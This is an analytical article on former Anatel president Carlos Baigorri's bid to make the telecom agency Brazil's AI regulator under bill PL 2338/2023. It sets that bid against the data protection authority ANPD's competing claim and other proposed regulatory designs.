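# Carlos Baigorri's proposal to make Anatel Brazil's AI regulator

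## Who Carlos Baigorri is and why the AI bill needed a regulator

Carlos Manuel Baigorri is a Brazilian economist and civil servant who led the National Telecommunications Agency (Anatel), the federal regulator of telecom networks, services and equipment, from April 2022 until November 2026. During those years Congress was debating a general artificial intelligence (AI) law, bill PL 2338/2023, and Baigorri argued that Anatel was ready to regulate AI. The main rival for the job was the ANPD, the country's data protection regulator. On 1 October 2026 the bill was still before the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Congress, so neither agency yet held the role by law.

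### Career and the presidency of Anatel

Anatel's official biography, *Carlos Manuel Baigorri*, lists a first degree in economics from the University of Brasília and a master's and doctorate in economics from the Catholic University of Brasília. Baigorri entered telecoms in 2006 as a consultant and data analyst for an association of mobile operators, and joined Anatel's permanent staff in 2009. Posts there included head of the competition department, head of the department that checks whether companies meet their obligations, and executive superintendent. Baigorri joined the agency's board in October 2020 and became its president on 14 April 2022.

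The length of that presidency was disputed before it began. Agency board members serve five-year terms and cannot serve two in a row. Baigorri already held a board seat whose term, by law, had started in November 2019, and a new five-year term as president would bring the total to seven years, ending on 4 November 2026. Audit staff at the federal court of accounts, which checks the legality of government bodies' actions, objected that this would be a forbidden reappointment. The case file, Tribunal de Contas da União's *TC 001.016/2022-9*, also records the government's reply that the presidency is a separate post with its own term. In March 2022 the court allowed the nomination on condition that the five years include the time Baigorri had already served.

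The Senate approved the nomination on 7 April 2022 by 41 votes to 4, with 3 abstentions, according to Senado Federal's *Mensagem (SF) n° 92, de 2021* (2021). The decree of appointment gave no end date and left that to the court. More than two years later, on 7 August 2024, the court held, with three members dissenting, that it had no power to review an appointment the Senate had approved, so the 2022 condition no longer applied. The court's prosecutor-general wanted to count the five years from November 2019, which would have ended the presidency in November 2024, a month before the Senate voted on the AI bill. By then even the government's lawyers had come to agree that time on the board should count. Baigorri therefore stayed in office because the court ruled that it lacked jurisdiction, without deciding whether seven years on the board were lawful.

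Under the same rules, a new term starts as soon as the previous one ends, even if the appointment comes later. The term of Baigorri's predecessor, Leonardo Euler de Morais, ended on 4 November 2021, according to the nomination papers in Senado Federal's *Avulso da MSF 92/2021* (2021), so Baigorri's five-year term would have ended on 4 November 2026. Alexandre Freire, a board member since December 2022 and already the vice-president, took over as interim president on 5 November, as Telecompaper's *Alexandre Freire steps in as Anatel interim president* reported. He was to stay until a new president took office, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Anatel formaliza indicação de Alexandre Freire para função de presidente interino* (2026). All of this fits an expired term much better than a resignation or a leave of absence, although some of the trade press still called Baigorri Anatel's president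 a week later.

Baigorri was by then a candidate for deputy secretary-general of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that coordinates the use of radio frequencies and sets telecom standards. Bucco (2026), in *Anatel busca patrocínio do setor para campanha de Baigorri na UIT*, described Anatel's public call in June for telecom and technology companies, unions and associations to sponsor consultants for his campaign, at 25,000 reais a share and 475,000 reais in all. The money would also support Brazil's bid to keep its seat on the ITU's council. Sponsors would pay the consultants directly, so no funds would pass through Anatel, but the call invited companies that the agency supervises to help pay for its president's campaign.

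The vote took place in Doha on 13 November. Baigorri led Adel Darwish of Bahrain by 56 votes to 54 in each of the first two ballots. In the third, he fell to 51 votes and was eliminated, finishing behind Darwish and a candidate from the Bahamas. Darwish won the final round with 90 of 177 votes, as TeleSemana's *Adel Darwish es elegido secretario general adjunto de la UIT* (2026) reported.

### What Anatel and the ANPD do

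Congress created Anatel in July 1997 through the General Telecommunications Law, a year before the government sold the state telephone monopoly, Telebrás. Private companies were about to run the networks, and the state needed a body to regulate them. Anatel licenses operators, assigns radio frequencies, certifies equipment such as mobile phones, sets service standards and fines companies that break the rules. According to Anatel's *Carlos Baigorri*, the leaflet for Baigorri's ITU campaign, the sector had more than 346 million telecom connections, and investment in 2024 was about 5 billion US dollars.

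Much of Anatel's strength comes from licensing, because an operator cannot lawfully sell connections in Brazil without the agency's permission. In September 2024, the satellite internet provider Starlink announced that it would not carry out a Supreme Court justice's order to block the social network X. Baigorri responded that Starlink could lose its licence, according to MercoPress' *National Telecommunications Agency (Anatel)*. Anatel also describes its purpose more broadly than its legal field might suggest. In *Planos de atuação para regulação e estratégias do setor de telecomunicações*, slides for a committee of the Chamber, Baigorri (2023) described the agency's mission as developing both connectivity and "digitalização", the country's move to digital technology.

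The ANPD enforces the LGPD, Brazil's general data protection law, which governs how companies and public bodies collect and use personal information. It oversees organizations across industries. A pharmacy chain that builds purchase histories from customers' taxpayer numbers has to follow the LGPD, and so do banks, schools and town halls. The ANPD writes the detailed rules, investigates complaints and leaks, and can fine a company up to 2% of its revenue in Brazil, capped at 50 million reais per violation.

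The ANPD's creation was less orderly than Anatel's. The LGPD, which Congress passed in July 2018, provided for a regulator, but President Michel Temer vetoed that part when he signed the law in August. Brazil's constitution allows only the president to propose laws that create federal bodies, and these articles had come from Congress. Temer then created the authority in December 2018 by provisional measure, which is similar to a decree, and Congress confirmed it the next year. The ANPD began as an office inside the Presidency, gained its own legal personality in 2022 and has since become a full regulatory agency.

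### What makes an agency independent

A Brazilian regulatory agency is part of the federal government but takes no orders from a minister. The ministry for the sector sets general policy, and the agency applies the law to particular companies. A company that loses a case can appeal to the agency's board and then go to court, but it cannot ask the minister to overturn the decision.

The rules on board members support this arrangement. The president of the Republic nominates them and the Senate must approve them. Their five-year terms are staggered so that, where possible, one ends each year, which makes it harder for a single government to replace the whole board at once. The law bars serving ministers, party officials and people with a stake in a company the agency regulates from the board. In the dispute over Baigorri's term, Antonio Anastasia, a dissenting member of the Tribunal de Contas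 da União, endorsed the view that the limit on terms exists partly to reduce the risk of capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control.

Agencies are less independent in their finances. An agency decides how to spend its own budget, but the funds come through the annual federal budget, and the government can propose less than the agency asked for. Congress oversees the agencies with the help of the court of accounts, and an agency's rules cannot go beyond the statutes it applies. Whichever body received the new AI mandate would therefore also need staff and money to carry it out.

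### What PL 2338/2023 would regulate

Senator Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced the bill in May 2023, based on a draft by a committee of jurists. It covers the development and use of AI by companies and the state, but exempts private, non-commercial use by individuals. Like the European Union's AI Act, it mainly works by placing heavier duties on those who build or use AI systems for purposes that could do more harm.

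The text the Senate passed bans uses of "excessive risk", including systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities to push them into harmful behaviour, abusive scoring of citizens by public authorities, and weapons that select and attack targets without human control. It also bans police use of live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions.

"High-risk" uses remain legal under conditions. They include screening job applicants, selecting students, deciding who receives a public benefit and helping doctors with a diagnosis. The organisations responsible must test the system for reliability and discriminatory bias, document how it works, and assess in advance how it could affect people's rights. Anyone affected by such a system can ask for an explanation, contest the result and request a human review. Systems outside these two groups, such as spam filters, carry much lighter duties.

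The bill's obligations depend mostly on how a model is used, so the same language model could be subject to few obligations when a shop uses it to write advertisements and many when the shop uses it to rank job applicants. The bill also contains separate duties for general-purpose and generative models, and rules on paying authors and artists whose work developers use for training.

The statute alone cannot make any of this work. If a hospital buys an AI system to read X-rays, the bill would require tests for reliability, but a legislature is badly placed to decide which tests to use, on which patients, and what error rate to accept, and it could not revise those decisions each time the technology changed. A regulator has to write the detailed rules and keep the list of high-risk uses up to date. It also has to read the assessments, receive reports of serious incidents, and inspect the hospital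 or the developer if the system starts to miss tumours. The Senate's text also provides for penalties, from a warning to a fine of up to 50 million reais per violation or an order to suspend the system. Imposing them requires a body with the legal power to do so and a procedure in which the accused can defend themselves.

Courts could do part of this work, as they do under Brazil's 2014 internet law, the Marco Civil da Internet, which created no new regulator and left much of its enforcement to judges. But a court usually acts after someone is harmed and sues, while most of the duties in the AI bill apply before a system reaches the public.

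### Coordinating, sectoral and residual regulators

AI is used in fields that already have regulators. The bill would keep those regulators and bring them into a national system for AI regulation and governance, the SIA, which divides the work into three roles.

The coordinating authority, which the bill calls the "competent authority", issues general rules and keeps the other regulators consistent. For instance, it might specify what every impact assessment must contain, so that a company selling the same software to a bank and a hospital does not have to prepare two incompatible documents.

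A sectoral authority applies AI rules within its own field. If a bank used AI to decide on loans, the Central Bank would supervise that use, because it already supervises the bank and knows how lending works. Anatel would do the same for a phone company that used AI to manage traffic on its network.

The residual regulator covers activities that have no regulator of their own. For example, it covers an online clothing shop that uses AI to screen applicants for its warehouse, because Brazil has no federal agency for retail the way it does for telecoms. The role could be very large, because so much of the economy has no specialised agency.

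The phrase "AI regulator" is ambiguous because one body can hold more than one of these roles. Anatel would supervise AI in telecoms under any version of this design. Any dispute could only be over the coordinating role, which came with authority over all activities that no existing agency covers.

### Stages of the bill

The bill drew more than 240 amendments in the Senate, and its final version displaced seven other AI bills. The dates below come from Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023), except for the first and last.

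- May 2023: Pacheco introduces the bill.
- 16 August 2023: the Senate's leadership orders joint consideration with other AI bills.
- 4 July 2024: Senator Eduardo Gomes, the rapporteur, who drafts the text for the vote, reads a revised version to the CTIA, the temporary Senate committee on AI. Five days later the committee postpones its decision.
- 5 December 2024: the CTIA approves the text.
- 10 December 2024: the full Senate passes it, with four senators recording their opposition.
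- 17 March 2025: the Senate sends the bill to the Chamber of Deputies.
- 1 October 2026: the bill is still before the Chamber.

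## Baigorri's case for Anatel, from digital platforms to AI

Baigorri's bid for new digital powers began with social networks. In early 2023 the Chamber was debating PL 2630, a bill that would have made large platforms assess the risks of their services, report on how they moderate content and act against certain illegal posts. Its rapporteur, Orlando Silva, had planned a new supervisory body but removed it from the text in April, after opponents attacked it as a censor. That left no regulator to enforce the bill's duties. The Chamber put off the vote on 2 May, and on 18 May Baigorri argued that Anatel should be the regulator.

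### The digital chain

At a seminar on the digital ecosystem at the University of Brasília on 18 May 2023, Baigorri said that Anatel had the capacity and institutional maturity to enforce whatever Congress approved in PL 2630, according to a press release from the agency. His main reason was that Anatel already regulated almost everything a platform depends on. "We are already in practically all the links in the chain", he said.

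The chain starts with the trenches that hold cables and the towers that hold antennas. Anatel regulates these through its competition rules and a federal law on antennas. The next link is equipment, both the operator's and the customer's, which the agency certifies against criteria that include physical safety and cybersecurity. Common protocols turn this equipment into a network, and Anatel sets rules for routing traffic and assigning numbers. Companies then sell telecom services over the network, and the agency's rules for these services cover consumer rights and access for people with disabilities.

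The last link is how customers use the network, which Anatel had only recently begun to regulate, because of abusive telemarketing. A call centre that places thousands of automated calls is not a telecom company, so it has no licence for Anatel to withdraw. But article 4 of the General Telecommunications Law requires users to use networks, services and equipment properly, and Anatel interpreted that duty as a limit on mass calling. In June 2022 it ordered phone companies to block, for 15 days, any customer that made at least 100,000 calls a day lasting three seconds or less. Anatel could therefore act against companies outside the telecom sector through its orders to phone companies.

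Baigorri extended this reasoning to platforms. Under article 61 of the same law, an internet application is a value-added service, which runs over a telecom network but is not a telecom service. Its provider has the rights and duties of a telecom user. A social network is therefore legally a customer of the phone companies, like a call centre, and has the same duty to use the network properly. Anatel had already asked for public comments on possible rules for large users, and Baigorri presented this request as a first step towards regulating them.

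The telemarketing precedent is of limited use for regulating online content, however. Mass calling overloads the network and disturbs its users, and an operator can measure and stop it without listening to the calls. A defamatory video uses the network in the same way as any other video, so a duty to use the network properly does not obviously forbid it. Baigorri described the subject matter of PL 2630 as an addition to Anatel's existing powers, which Congress would have to grant, and the point about users made that addition look small.

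Baigorri also wanted to apply a telecom rule directly to the platforms. In a debate in the Chamber, he argued that platforms should verify accounts as standard practice rather than sell verification as a product. *Plataformas digitais*, an article on the telecom news site TeleSíntese, reported that he offered the law on registering prepaid phone customers as a model Congress could adapt.

### Staff, offices and enforcement

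On 22 August 2023, Baigorri presented Anatel's strategic plan to the Senate's infrastructure committee. The transcript, Senado Federal's *32ª Reunião da Comissão de Serviços de Infraestrutura* (2023), contains his fullest account of what Anatel could bring to a wider role. The agency had an office in each of the 27 capitals and about 1,400 staff, half of them outside Brasília. Baigorri's slides described it as the only regulator with more than 700 inspectors. Anatel also worked with the federal police, the tax service and the intelligence agency.

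Baigorri then argued that the country already treated Anatel as its digital regulator. People whose WhatsApp accounts had been cloned called the agency for help. The federal police went to Anatel after someone hacked a justice minister's Telegram account, and the Supreme Court did the same when it wanted to block Telegram or a website that spread false news. Baigorri saw this as recognition of the agency's maturity and results.

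These examples support the narrower claim that the Supreme Court turns to Anatel because the agency can pass an order to thousands of internet providers at once, without regulating Telegram. Anatel has experience with this kind of enforcement. It set a target of 12 orders by the end of 2024 to block internet addresses used by unapproved television boxes or used to offer pirated programmes, and it reported to the Chamber that it had reached 17 by June 2023.

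Baigorri also told the senators that Anatel had helped build a market. When he joined the agency in 2009, he said, the government aimed to give people a connection of one megabit per second, and by 2023 the average was 415. He gave most of the credit to competition. Rules that Anatel had adopted about ten years earlier had helped some 20,000 small broadband companies enter the market. Complaints had also fallen, from 0.62 to 0.46 per thousand customers. This is good evidence that Anatel can regulate an industry without stifling it, though that industry is telecommunications, which Congress created the agency to regulate.

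AI hardly came up in the presentation, though Baigorri mentioned it as one of the subjects on which Anatel represents Brazil at the ITU. He said the General Telecommunications Law dated from the age of the fixed telephone and was outdated. Anatel, he added, had hired researchers at the University of Brasília to develop a new legal framework for the digital ecosystem.

### Balbino's testimony to the CTIA

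Two months later, on 24 October, the Senate's temporary committee on AI held a hearing on how to organise AI regulation. Baigorri sent Abraão Balbino e Silva, then Anatel's executive superintendent, to speak for him and the agency. The transcript, Senado Federal's *9ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2023), therefore records Balbino's words.

Balbino began with Anatel's record of adapting as telecommunications moved from fixed lines and payphones to mobile phones, broadband and satellites. He said AI had grown out of information and communication technology and was part of the same digital ecosystem. He had chaired the commission that produced a United Nations resolution on AI. Anatel was about to sign an agreement with Unesco, the UN's cultural and scientific organisation, to study how Brazil applied Unesco's recommendation on AI ethics.

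Most of the testimony was about how long a new regulator takes to become effective. Balbino argued that existing state bodies already had the powers to deal with complex risks such as election deepfakes, and that nobody could, in one year, create a body able to inspect and monitor all this. He said a regulator needs autonomy, technically capable staff and a working culture, which develops only as people learn which practices succeed. He warned that a new rule may have no effect for five or ten years while the body in charge of it matures.

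He also wanted a light law that would set out principles and require transparency about how developers build algorithms and use data before it banned anything. He argued that if Brazil held back its own developers, Brazilians would end up using foreign systems with foreign biases. He thought strict rules written in 2023 could hinder 6G, the mobile technology then due in ten to twelve years, which he expected to have AI built into the network from the start.

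Balbino never asked the committee to make Anatel the coordinating authority, and he cautioned senators against trying to favour "bodies A or B" before anyone understood the technology well enough. Still, the regulator he described looked a lot like his own agency, which was 25 years old. The ANPD, which its director Miriam Wimmer had just proposed for the central role, had operated for less than three years. Balbino made a strong case against creating a regulator from scratch, but a much weaker one for choosing Anatel over another existing body.

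### The claim to be ready for AI

In early 2024, Congress was waiting for the government to choose the AI regulator, and Anatel and the ANPD were the main contenders, according to vLex's *AI regulations bill pending government clarification*. The office of the president's chief of staff was preparing a recommendation, and the rapporteur, Eduardo Gomes, hoped to present his report by the beginning of April. The government could write its choice into the bill or announce it by provisional decree soon after the law took effect.

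The Rio Times described the same contest and reported that Baigorri claimed Anatel was ready to regulate AI, citing the technology's potential to raise productivity if used responsibly. The article paraphrases him without giving a date or occasion, so it is weak evidence of how he argued his case.

The agencies were competing to become the coordinating authority, which under the bill would "ensure, implement, and monitor compliance" with the whole law. The same body would also be the residual regulator, as Palma (2025) notes in a legal opinion on a later version of the bill. Anatel's sectoral role was never in doubt, so Baigorri's claim to be ready makes sense only as a bid for the coordinating role.

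The productivity argument does little to support Anatel's bid, because it is a reason to regulate AI lightly, which any agency could do. Baigorri cited Anatel's staff, regional offices and enforcement record in his 2023 speeches on platforms and the digital ecosystem, and Balbino cited its independence and institutional maturity in his testimony. Together these points make the strongest case for Anatel, but Baigorri did not present them all in a single argument about AI.

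Meanwhile, Anatel's work on AI remained closely tied to telecoms. In April 2024 it invited comments on connectivity as a platform for AI and other new technologies. According to Demarest's *ANATEL opens an RFC to discuss the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2024), a law firm's note to clients, Anatel wanted to diagnose the opportunities and risks of AI in providing telecom services. Later that month, Gomes proposed a text that placed sectoral bodies ("such as Anatel and the Central Bank", in ANPD's 2024 summary) under a coordinator that the executive would choose.

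Baigorri kept to the idea of a single chain after the Senate voted to make the ANPD the coordinator. According to TeleSíntese, he said at the Fundação Getulio Vargas, a Brazilian university, in about October 2025 that the line between telecom and digital services was disappearing.

### Hiring, credit and medicine

The argument from the chain is about infrastructure, but most of the high-risk uses in PL 2338/2023 are decisions about people. Suppose a company ranks job applicants with software that marks down women. The harm is the same whether the software runs on a remote server or on a computer in the company's office. If it runs online, its provider may count as a telecom user under article 61, but an unfair ranking does not misuse the network. Anatel would need a new power from Congress to act, as would any agency without authority over employment.

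Just before Balbino spoke at the October 2023 hearing, Rodrigo da Silva Ferreira, the data protection officer of Brazil's national mint, argued that regulation should follow the risk and not the technology. The danger in automated credit scoring and hiring, he said, is discrimination, and a simple fixed rule that rejects women of childbearing age discriminates without any AI. A diagnostic system will sometimes be wrong, but perhaps less often than a doctor, so someone has to weigh its benefits against its risks, as regulators do with medicines. Ferreira concluded that sectoral regulators should write the detailed rules and the government should coordinate them. He opposed having any central AI authority, an objection that applies to the ANPD as much as to Anatel.

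Balbino said that no law could build a productive culture of AI regulation if it ignored the regulatory culture of each sector. This concedes much of Ferreira's point, and Balbino did not claim that control of networks brings expertise in credit or medicine. When he spoke again, he brought up medicines himself. He said that some AI systems would probably need approval or certification one day, but that people were already debating who would certify them when nobody yet knew which ones. He compared this to the tail wagging the dog. That is a fair criticism of the order in which the Senate was working, but it is also a reason not to name any coordinator at that stage, including Anatel.

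A better defence of Anatel is that it has decades of experience in the work a coordinating authority has to do: writing general rules, consulting the public, running proceedings that survive in court and imposing penalties. The Central Bank and the health regulator, Anvisa, would still judge loans and X-rays. Anatel also knows how to certify products before they reach the market. And it can have internet providers block access, which could be the only sanction that works against a foreign AI service with no office in Brazil.

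This defence is reasonably convincing for coordination. It is weaker for blocking, because another regulator or a court could ask Anatel to block a service without putting Anatel in charge of AI. It fails for the residual role, in which the coordinator itself would have to decide whether a shop's hiring software treats applicants fairly. Anatel's inspectors check radio signals, equipment and service quality. They would be a useful base for an AI inspectorate, but Anatel would still have to hire or train people who can test a model for discrimination.

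### What became of the platform bid

PL 2630 never came to a vote in the Chamber. In April 2024 Arthur Lira, then the Chamber's president, set the text aside and announced a working group to write a new one, but the group did not produce a replacement. Congress later dealt with parts of the subject separately and gave most of the new powers to agencies other than Anatel.

The ECA Digital, a law protecting children online, came first, in September 2025. It says that digital services children are likely to use must prevent harm to them, with measures such as age checks and parental controls. The government assigned enforcement to the ANPD. Anatel received a supporting role, relaying blocking orders to internet providers, which is close to what it already did for the courts.

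The ANPD has since taken up more of the issues covered by PL 2630. In its draft agenda for 2026, it planned rules on platforms' duty of care that would define which providers have this duty, what counts as a systemic failure and how the duty relates to the obligations in the ECA Digital. These decisions concern the content of online services and required the kind of regulator that Baigorri had offered to provide in 2023.

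Oversight of competition between platforms is going to Cade, the federal competition authority. On 3 December 2026 the Chamber passed PL 4675/25, a government bill on digital markets, and sent it to the Senate. Câmara dos Deputados' *Câmara conclui votação do projeto que regulamenta concorrência de mercados digitais* reported that the bill would create a department in Cade to investigate technology companies of systemic importance and prepare special obligations for them. Cade's existing tribunal would take the final decisions. Companies could, for example, be required to let rival systems exchange data with their own. Anatel's years of dealing with dominant phone companies would have counted in this part of platform regulation, but Cade already handles competition cases across the whole economy.

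Anatel seems to have adjusted to this division. Its slides for a student hackathon in October 2025 still listed AI and digital platforms as areas where it was expanding its work, but named the ANPD in brackets beside AI, and the ANPD and Cade beside platforms (Anatel, 2025). AI is one of 32 items on its proposed regulatory agenda for 2027 and 2028, alongside cybersecurity, according to *Agenda 2027-2028 da Anatel tem IA, cibersegurança e revisão do STFC* (Bucco, 2026). In July 2026 the agency asked operators, internet providers, academics and the public how the telecom sector was using AI, according to *Anatel abre nova tomada de subsídios sobre IA nas telecomunicações* (TeleSíntese, 2026).

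### The cybersecurity bid

By then the agency was seeking a different national role, in cybersecurity. At an industry conference in May 2026, board member Edson Holanda called for Anatel to take on new powers in the field. Gustavo Santana Borges, who held Balbino's former post of executive superintendent, explained the proposal in *Anatel explica por que quer coordenar a cibersegurança do país*, an interview with Bucco (2026). He said Anatel wanted to coordinate national cybersecurity policy, with common guidelines for different industries and levels of government.

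Borges's reasons were similar to those Baigorri and Balbino gave in 2023. Hospitals were replacing paper records with electronic ones, and farms, factories and public services had come to depend on connectivity, cloud computing and AI. This made them more productive but also more exposed to attack. Borges argued that Brazil needed one body to coordinate its defences, and that Anatel could start quickly because it already had a regulatory structure, offices across the country and almost three decades of experience supervising critical telecom infrastructure.

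The chain argument suits cybersecurity better than it suits AI. Many attacks travel over networks Anatel supervises, and some use equipment it certifies. Baigorri told senators in 2023 that criminals could hijack pirate television boxes in people's homes to attack other networks, a threat that a telecom regulator can act against directly. A hospital that leaves its patient records unprotected is a harder case because the weakness is in its own systems. Anatel would have to work through Anvisa or gain authority over organisations it has never regulated.

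## The case for the ANPD and for other designs

The ANPD based its bid on the law it already enforced. Miriam Wimmer, one of its directors, made the case at the Senate committee's hearing of 24 October 2023, shortly before Balbino spoke for Anatel. The agency published draft amendments in May 2024 as ANPD's *PL 2338* (2024), and called itself the most suitable body to coordinate AI regulation.

### What the LGPD and the AI bill share

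In the Senado Federal transcript, Wimmer starts with the rights that the LGPD and the AI bill share. If software rejects a bank customer's loan application, the customer can already ask for a review under the LGPD, because the decision relies on personal data. The AI bill contains a similar right, along with rights to an explanation and transparency.

The LGPD and the AI bill also use similar methods. Under the LGPD, organisations should assess the risks of handling personal data and choose safeguards accordingly. The main tool for this is a data protection impact report, and the bill's algorithmic impact assessment would do much the same for an AI system. Both texts require organisations to report serious incidents and the regulator to consult the public before issuing rules. If separate agencies enforced them, the bank might have to write two reports on one credit model and follow two interpretations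 of the right to review.

Wimmer admitted that the overlap has limits. The LGPD covers incidents that involve personal data, but an AI system can fail without exposing any. The rapporteur's text of April 2024 listed 14 high-risk uses, and about 12 of them, including hiring, credit, school admissions and border control, normally depend on data about people. The clearest exceptions are self-driving vehicles and the control of traffic, water and electricity networks, where the danger is a crash or a blackout and experience with privacy law is of little help.

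### One central authority among many regulators

The LGPD applies to every industry and almost all of government, so the ANPD already worked with Anatel, the Central Bank, the securities regulator and the authorities for health and education. Wimmer said it was a mistake to contrast centralised with decentralised regulation. Under the LGPD the other regulators keep their powers, and one authority has the final say within the administration on what the law means. Wimmer proposed a similar arrangement for AI, with four parts:

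- The government would make policy and keep Brazil's national AI strategy up to date.
- A central regulator would interpret the AI law and enforce it.
- A permanent forum would bring the sectoral regulators together to agree on common positions.
- A consultative council would give different parts of society a say. Wimmer left its membership open.

The amendments of May 2024 gave more power to the central regulator, the coordinating authority. It alone could impose the AI law's penalties, and its powers over AI would prevail over the related powers of other public bodies. It would have to consult the sectoral regulators before writing rules for their fields, and again before imposing the heaviest penalties, such as suspending a system, on companies they supervise. The ANPD also wanted to delete an article that let sectoral regulators make exceptions to the high-risk list, arguing that its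 redraft of earlier articles already dealt with classification.

For a hospital's diagnostic system, Anvisa could still act under health law, but only the coordinator could fine the hospital under the AI law. The ANPD's reason was that people's rights should not change completely from one industry to the next. The arrangement follows the LGPD model that Wimmer had described, so it was not a reversal. But it weakens the assurance that a central body leaves sectoral regulators' powers intact, because those regulators would only be consulted on enforcing the new law.

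### A new body, a joint authority or a council

Paula Guedes Fernandes da Silva, a researcher at Data Privacy Brasil, said in the organisation's July 2023 article *AI in Brazil* that the ideal regulator would be an authority created specifically for AI. It would combine legal and technical expertise with broad powers and full independence. Such a body would not be inclined to treat every AI problem as a matter of privacy or networks. Guedes explained that the bill could not create one because of the same rule that had led Temer to veto the LGPD's regulator in 2018. If the ANPD were chosen, Guedes said, the state would first have to remedy the agency's shortage of staff and money.

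The president appointed the ANPD's first directors only in November 2020, more than two years after Congress passed the LGPD. This delay supports Balbino's point about how slowly new bodies start, and it counts against a new AI authority more than against the ANPD, which had already been through that stage.

In the same article, Fernanda Galera Soler, a professor at the Fundação Getulio Vargas, doubted that the ANPD could work across all the industries and disciplines involved. Soler suggested an authority made up of several bodies, including the ANPD. The idea had come up in the committee of jurists that drafted the bill. A joint authority would have experts on credit and medicine from its first day. But members with different mandates would have to agree before it could act, and a company might not know which of them to answer to.

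Senator Marcos Pontes, a former science minister who chaired the October hearing, wanted each agency to deal with AI in its own field. A central point, which "could be a council, for example", would gather information from all of them and make decisions for the country. Pontes presented this as one idea under discussion. It resembles Wimmer's forum of regulators, except that the council would make the decisions and no single regulator would have authority over the others. But a council of existing regulators would have no member responsible for the online clothing shop that screens warehouse applicants with AI, so someone would still have to be the residual regulator.

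Hélio Ferreira Moraes, who spoke for the Brazil-Canada Chamber of Commerce, proposed a narrower central authority. He worried that a single body would apply the same standard to health, insurance and finance. The authority would handle only questions that cut across industries or are specific to AI, and the sectoral agencies would assess the risks in their own markets. The central authority's members would include academics, philosophers, technologists and people from industry.

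### Objections to a strong centre

Ferreira, of the national mint, opposed any central authority partly because coordinating policy across the state means choosing between public aims, which he considered a job for elected politicians and not for "the technocracy of a regulator". He also expected overlaps between regulators. One company may train a model, a second may build a product on it and a third may sell a service based on that product. Each may answer to a different regulator, and a coordinator would add another.

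Ferreira argues that the ANPD, whose main task is to protect personal data, might block a remedy for discrimination. A model is often less accurate for groups that are rare in its training data. To correct this, a developer may need additional sensitive data about those groups, such as their race or health, but the LGPD restricts its use. Ferreira wanted the law to create an explicit exception for this purpose.

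The ANPD's amendments suggest that it understood the problem. The rapporteur's text barred public bodies from processing data on race, colour or ethnicity in biometric systems unless a specific rule allowed it. The ANPD proposed removing that ban, arguing that the law should forbid unlawful discrimination, not the use of the data. This is only one clause, but it is some evidence that the ANPD does not have the reflex Ferreira feared.

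The software industry objected mainly to the breadth of the bill. Loren Spíndola, of the Brazilian software companies' association Abes, told the hearing that there was no legal vacuum, because consumer, civil, criminal and data protection law already gave people a remedy in court. She wanted general principles first, then specific rules for uses that needed them, such as self-driving cars, with the existing regulators taking part. This approach would spare small companies much paperwork, but most of the remedies she named come only after someone has been harmed. She did not argue against the ANPD itself, and praised its plan for supervised AI trials.

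Brazil's internet steering committee, CGI.br, which brings together government, business, academia and civil society, later backed the ANPD. CGI.br's *Nota Pública sobre PL 2.338/2023 e regulação de sistemas de Inteligência Artificial* (2025) welcomed the agency as coordinator because the role fitted its duties under the LGPD and the new children's online safety law. The committee also insisted that the system respect the legal powers of sectoral regulators.

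CGI.br supported the ANPD as first among several regulators, a weaker position than the agency had sought. In a 2026 technical note, CGI.br proposed letting a sectoral authority or the residual regulator conduct proceedings against a developer who repeatedly failed to prevent banned uses. This is hard to reconcile with the exclusive power to punish that the ANPD had requested in 2024.

### Rights, growth and the ANPD's record on AI

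The choice of agency reflected a disagreement about the purpose of AI regulation. Balbino and Spíndola complained that the debate focused on risks and neglected what AI could do for the economy. On that view, Anatel was a natural candidate because it had helped build a competitive broadband market. Wimmer answered that the LGPD encourages responsible use of personal data rather than prohibiting its use, and that an AI law would have to strike the same balance between innovation and rights.

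As evidence, Wimmer cited the ANPD's consultation on a regulatory sandbox, in which companies test new products under a regulator's supervision. The sandbox went ahead on a small scale, and the agency had selected three start-ups for it by December 2025, according to a presentation the ANPD's president gave to the Chamber (Ortunho Junior, 2025, *Importância, planejamento, propostas e ações da Agência Nacional de Proteção de Dados*).

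The ANPD had faced a tougher test after Meta changed its privacy policy on 26 June 2024 to let it train generative AI on its users' information. On 2 July the ANPD suspended the new policy as a preventive measure and threatened a fine of 50,000 reais a day, the news site Congresso em Foco reported. Meta called the decision a setback for innovation. Wimmer said that innovation could not come "at any cost", and argued at the same press conference that the ANPD could oversee AI once Congress passed a law.

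Each side could cite this case. Companies saw it as confirmation that a data protection agency would put rights first. It also showed that the ANPD could intervene quickly, without an AI law, in how one of the largest technology companies trained its AI models. A regulator that starts from rights also fits the bill's list of high-risk uses better than one that starts from infrastructure. But to carry out the bill's chapters on innovation, the regulator would also have to be willing to let companies experiment, and three start-ups are too few to show whether the ANPD is.

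By late 2025 the ANPD's inspections had covered pharmacy loyalty schemes, WhatsApp's privacy policy, TikTok's treatment of children, the misuse of pensioners' data to sell loans, and facial recognition in football stadiums. This range is good evidence against Soler's doubt about its reach across industries, though all the cases concerned personal data.

### Staff, money and enforcement

The strongest argument against the ANPD was its size. The table compares the figures each agency gave to Congress. The staff figures are two years apart, and the discretionary budget excludes mandatory costs such as salaries.

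| | Anatel | ANPD |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | about 1,400 (August 2023) | 157 (2025) |
| Discretionary budget, 2025 | 280.2 million reais | 14.0 million reais |
| Discretionary budget proposed for 2026 | 205.1 million reais | 15.5 million reais |
| Enforcement | 17 orders to block pirate television services (by June 2023) | 27 inspections completed, 55 under way, 6 sanctions (2021 to December 2025) |

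Anatel had about nine times as many staff as the ANPD and, in 2025, twenty times the discretionary budget. The agencies' enforcement figures can't be compared in the same way, because blocking orders and data protection inspections are different kinds of work, and blocking orders are a small part of what Anatel's inspectors do. The staff and budget gaps also overstate Anatel's advantage, since it would still need most of its staff for telecoms.

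The ANPD's staff had grown every year, from 50 in 2021, but its budget had shrunk. Ortunho Junior put the budget at 38.1 million reais in 2022, and by 2025 it had fallen by almost two thirds. The agency estimated that it would need 24.7 million in 2026 to continue as it was, and 39.0 million to expand. The government proposed less than two thirds of the lower figure. Of the 12 regulatory agencies in the presentation, the ANPD had by far the smallest budget.

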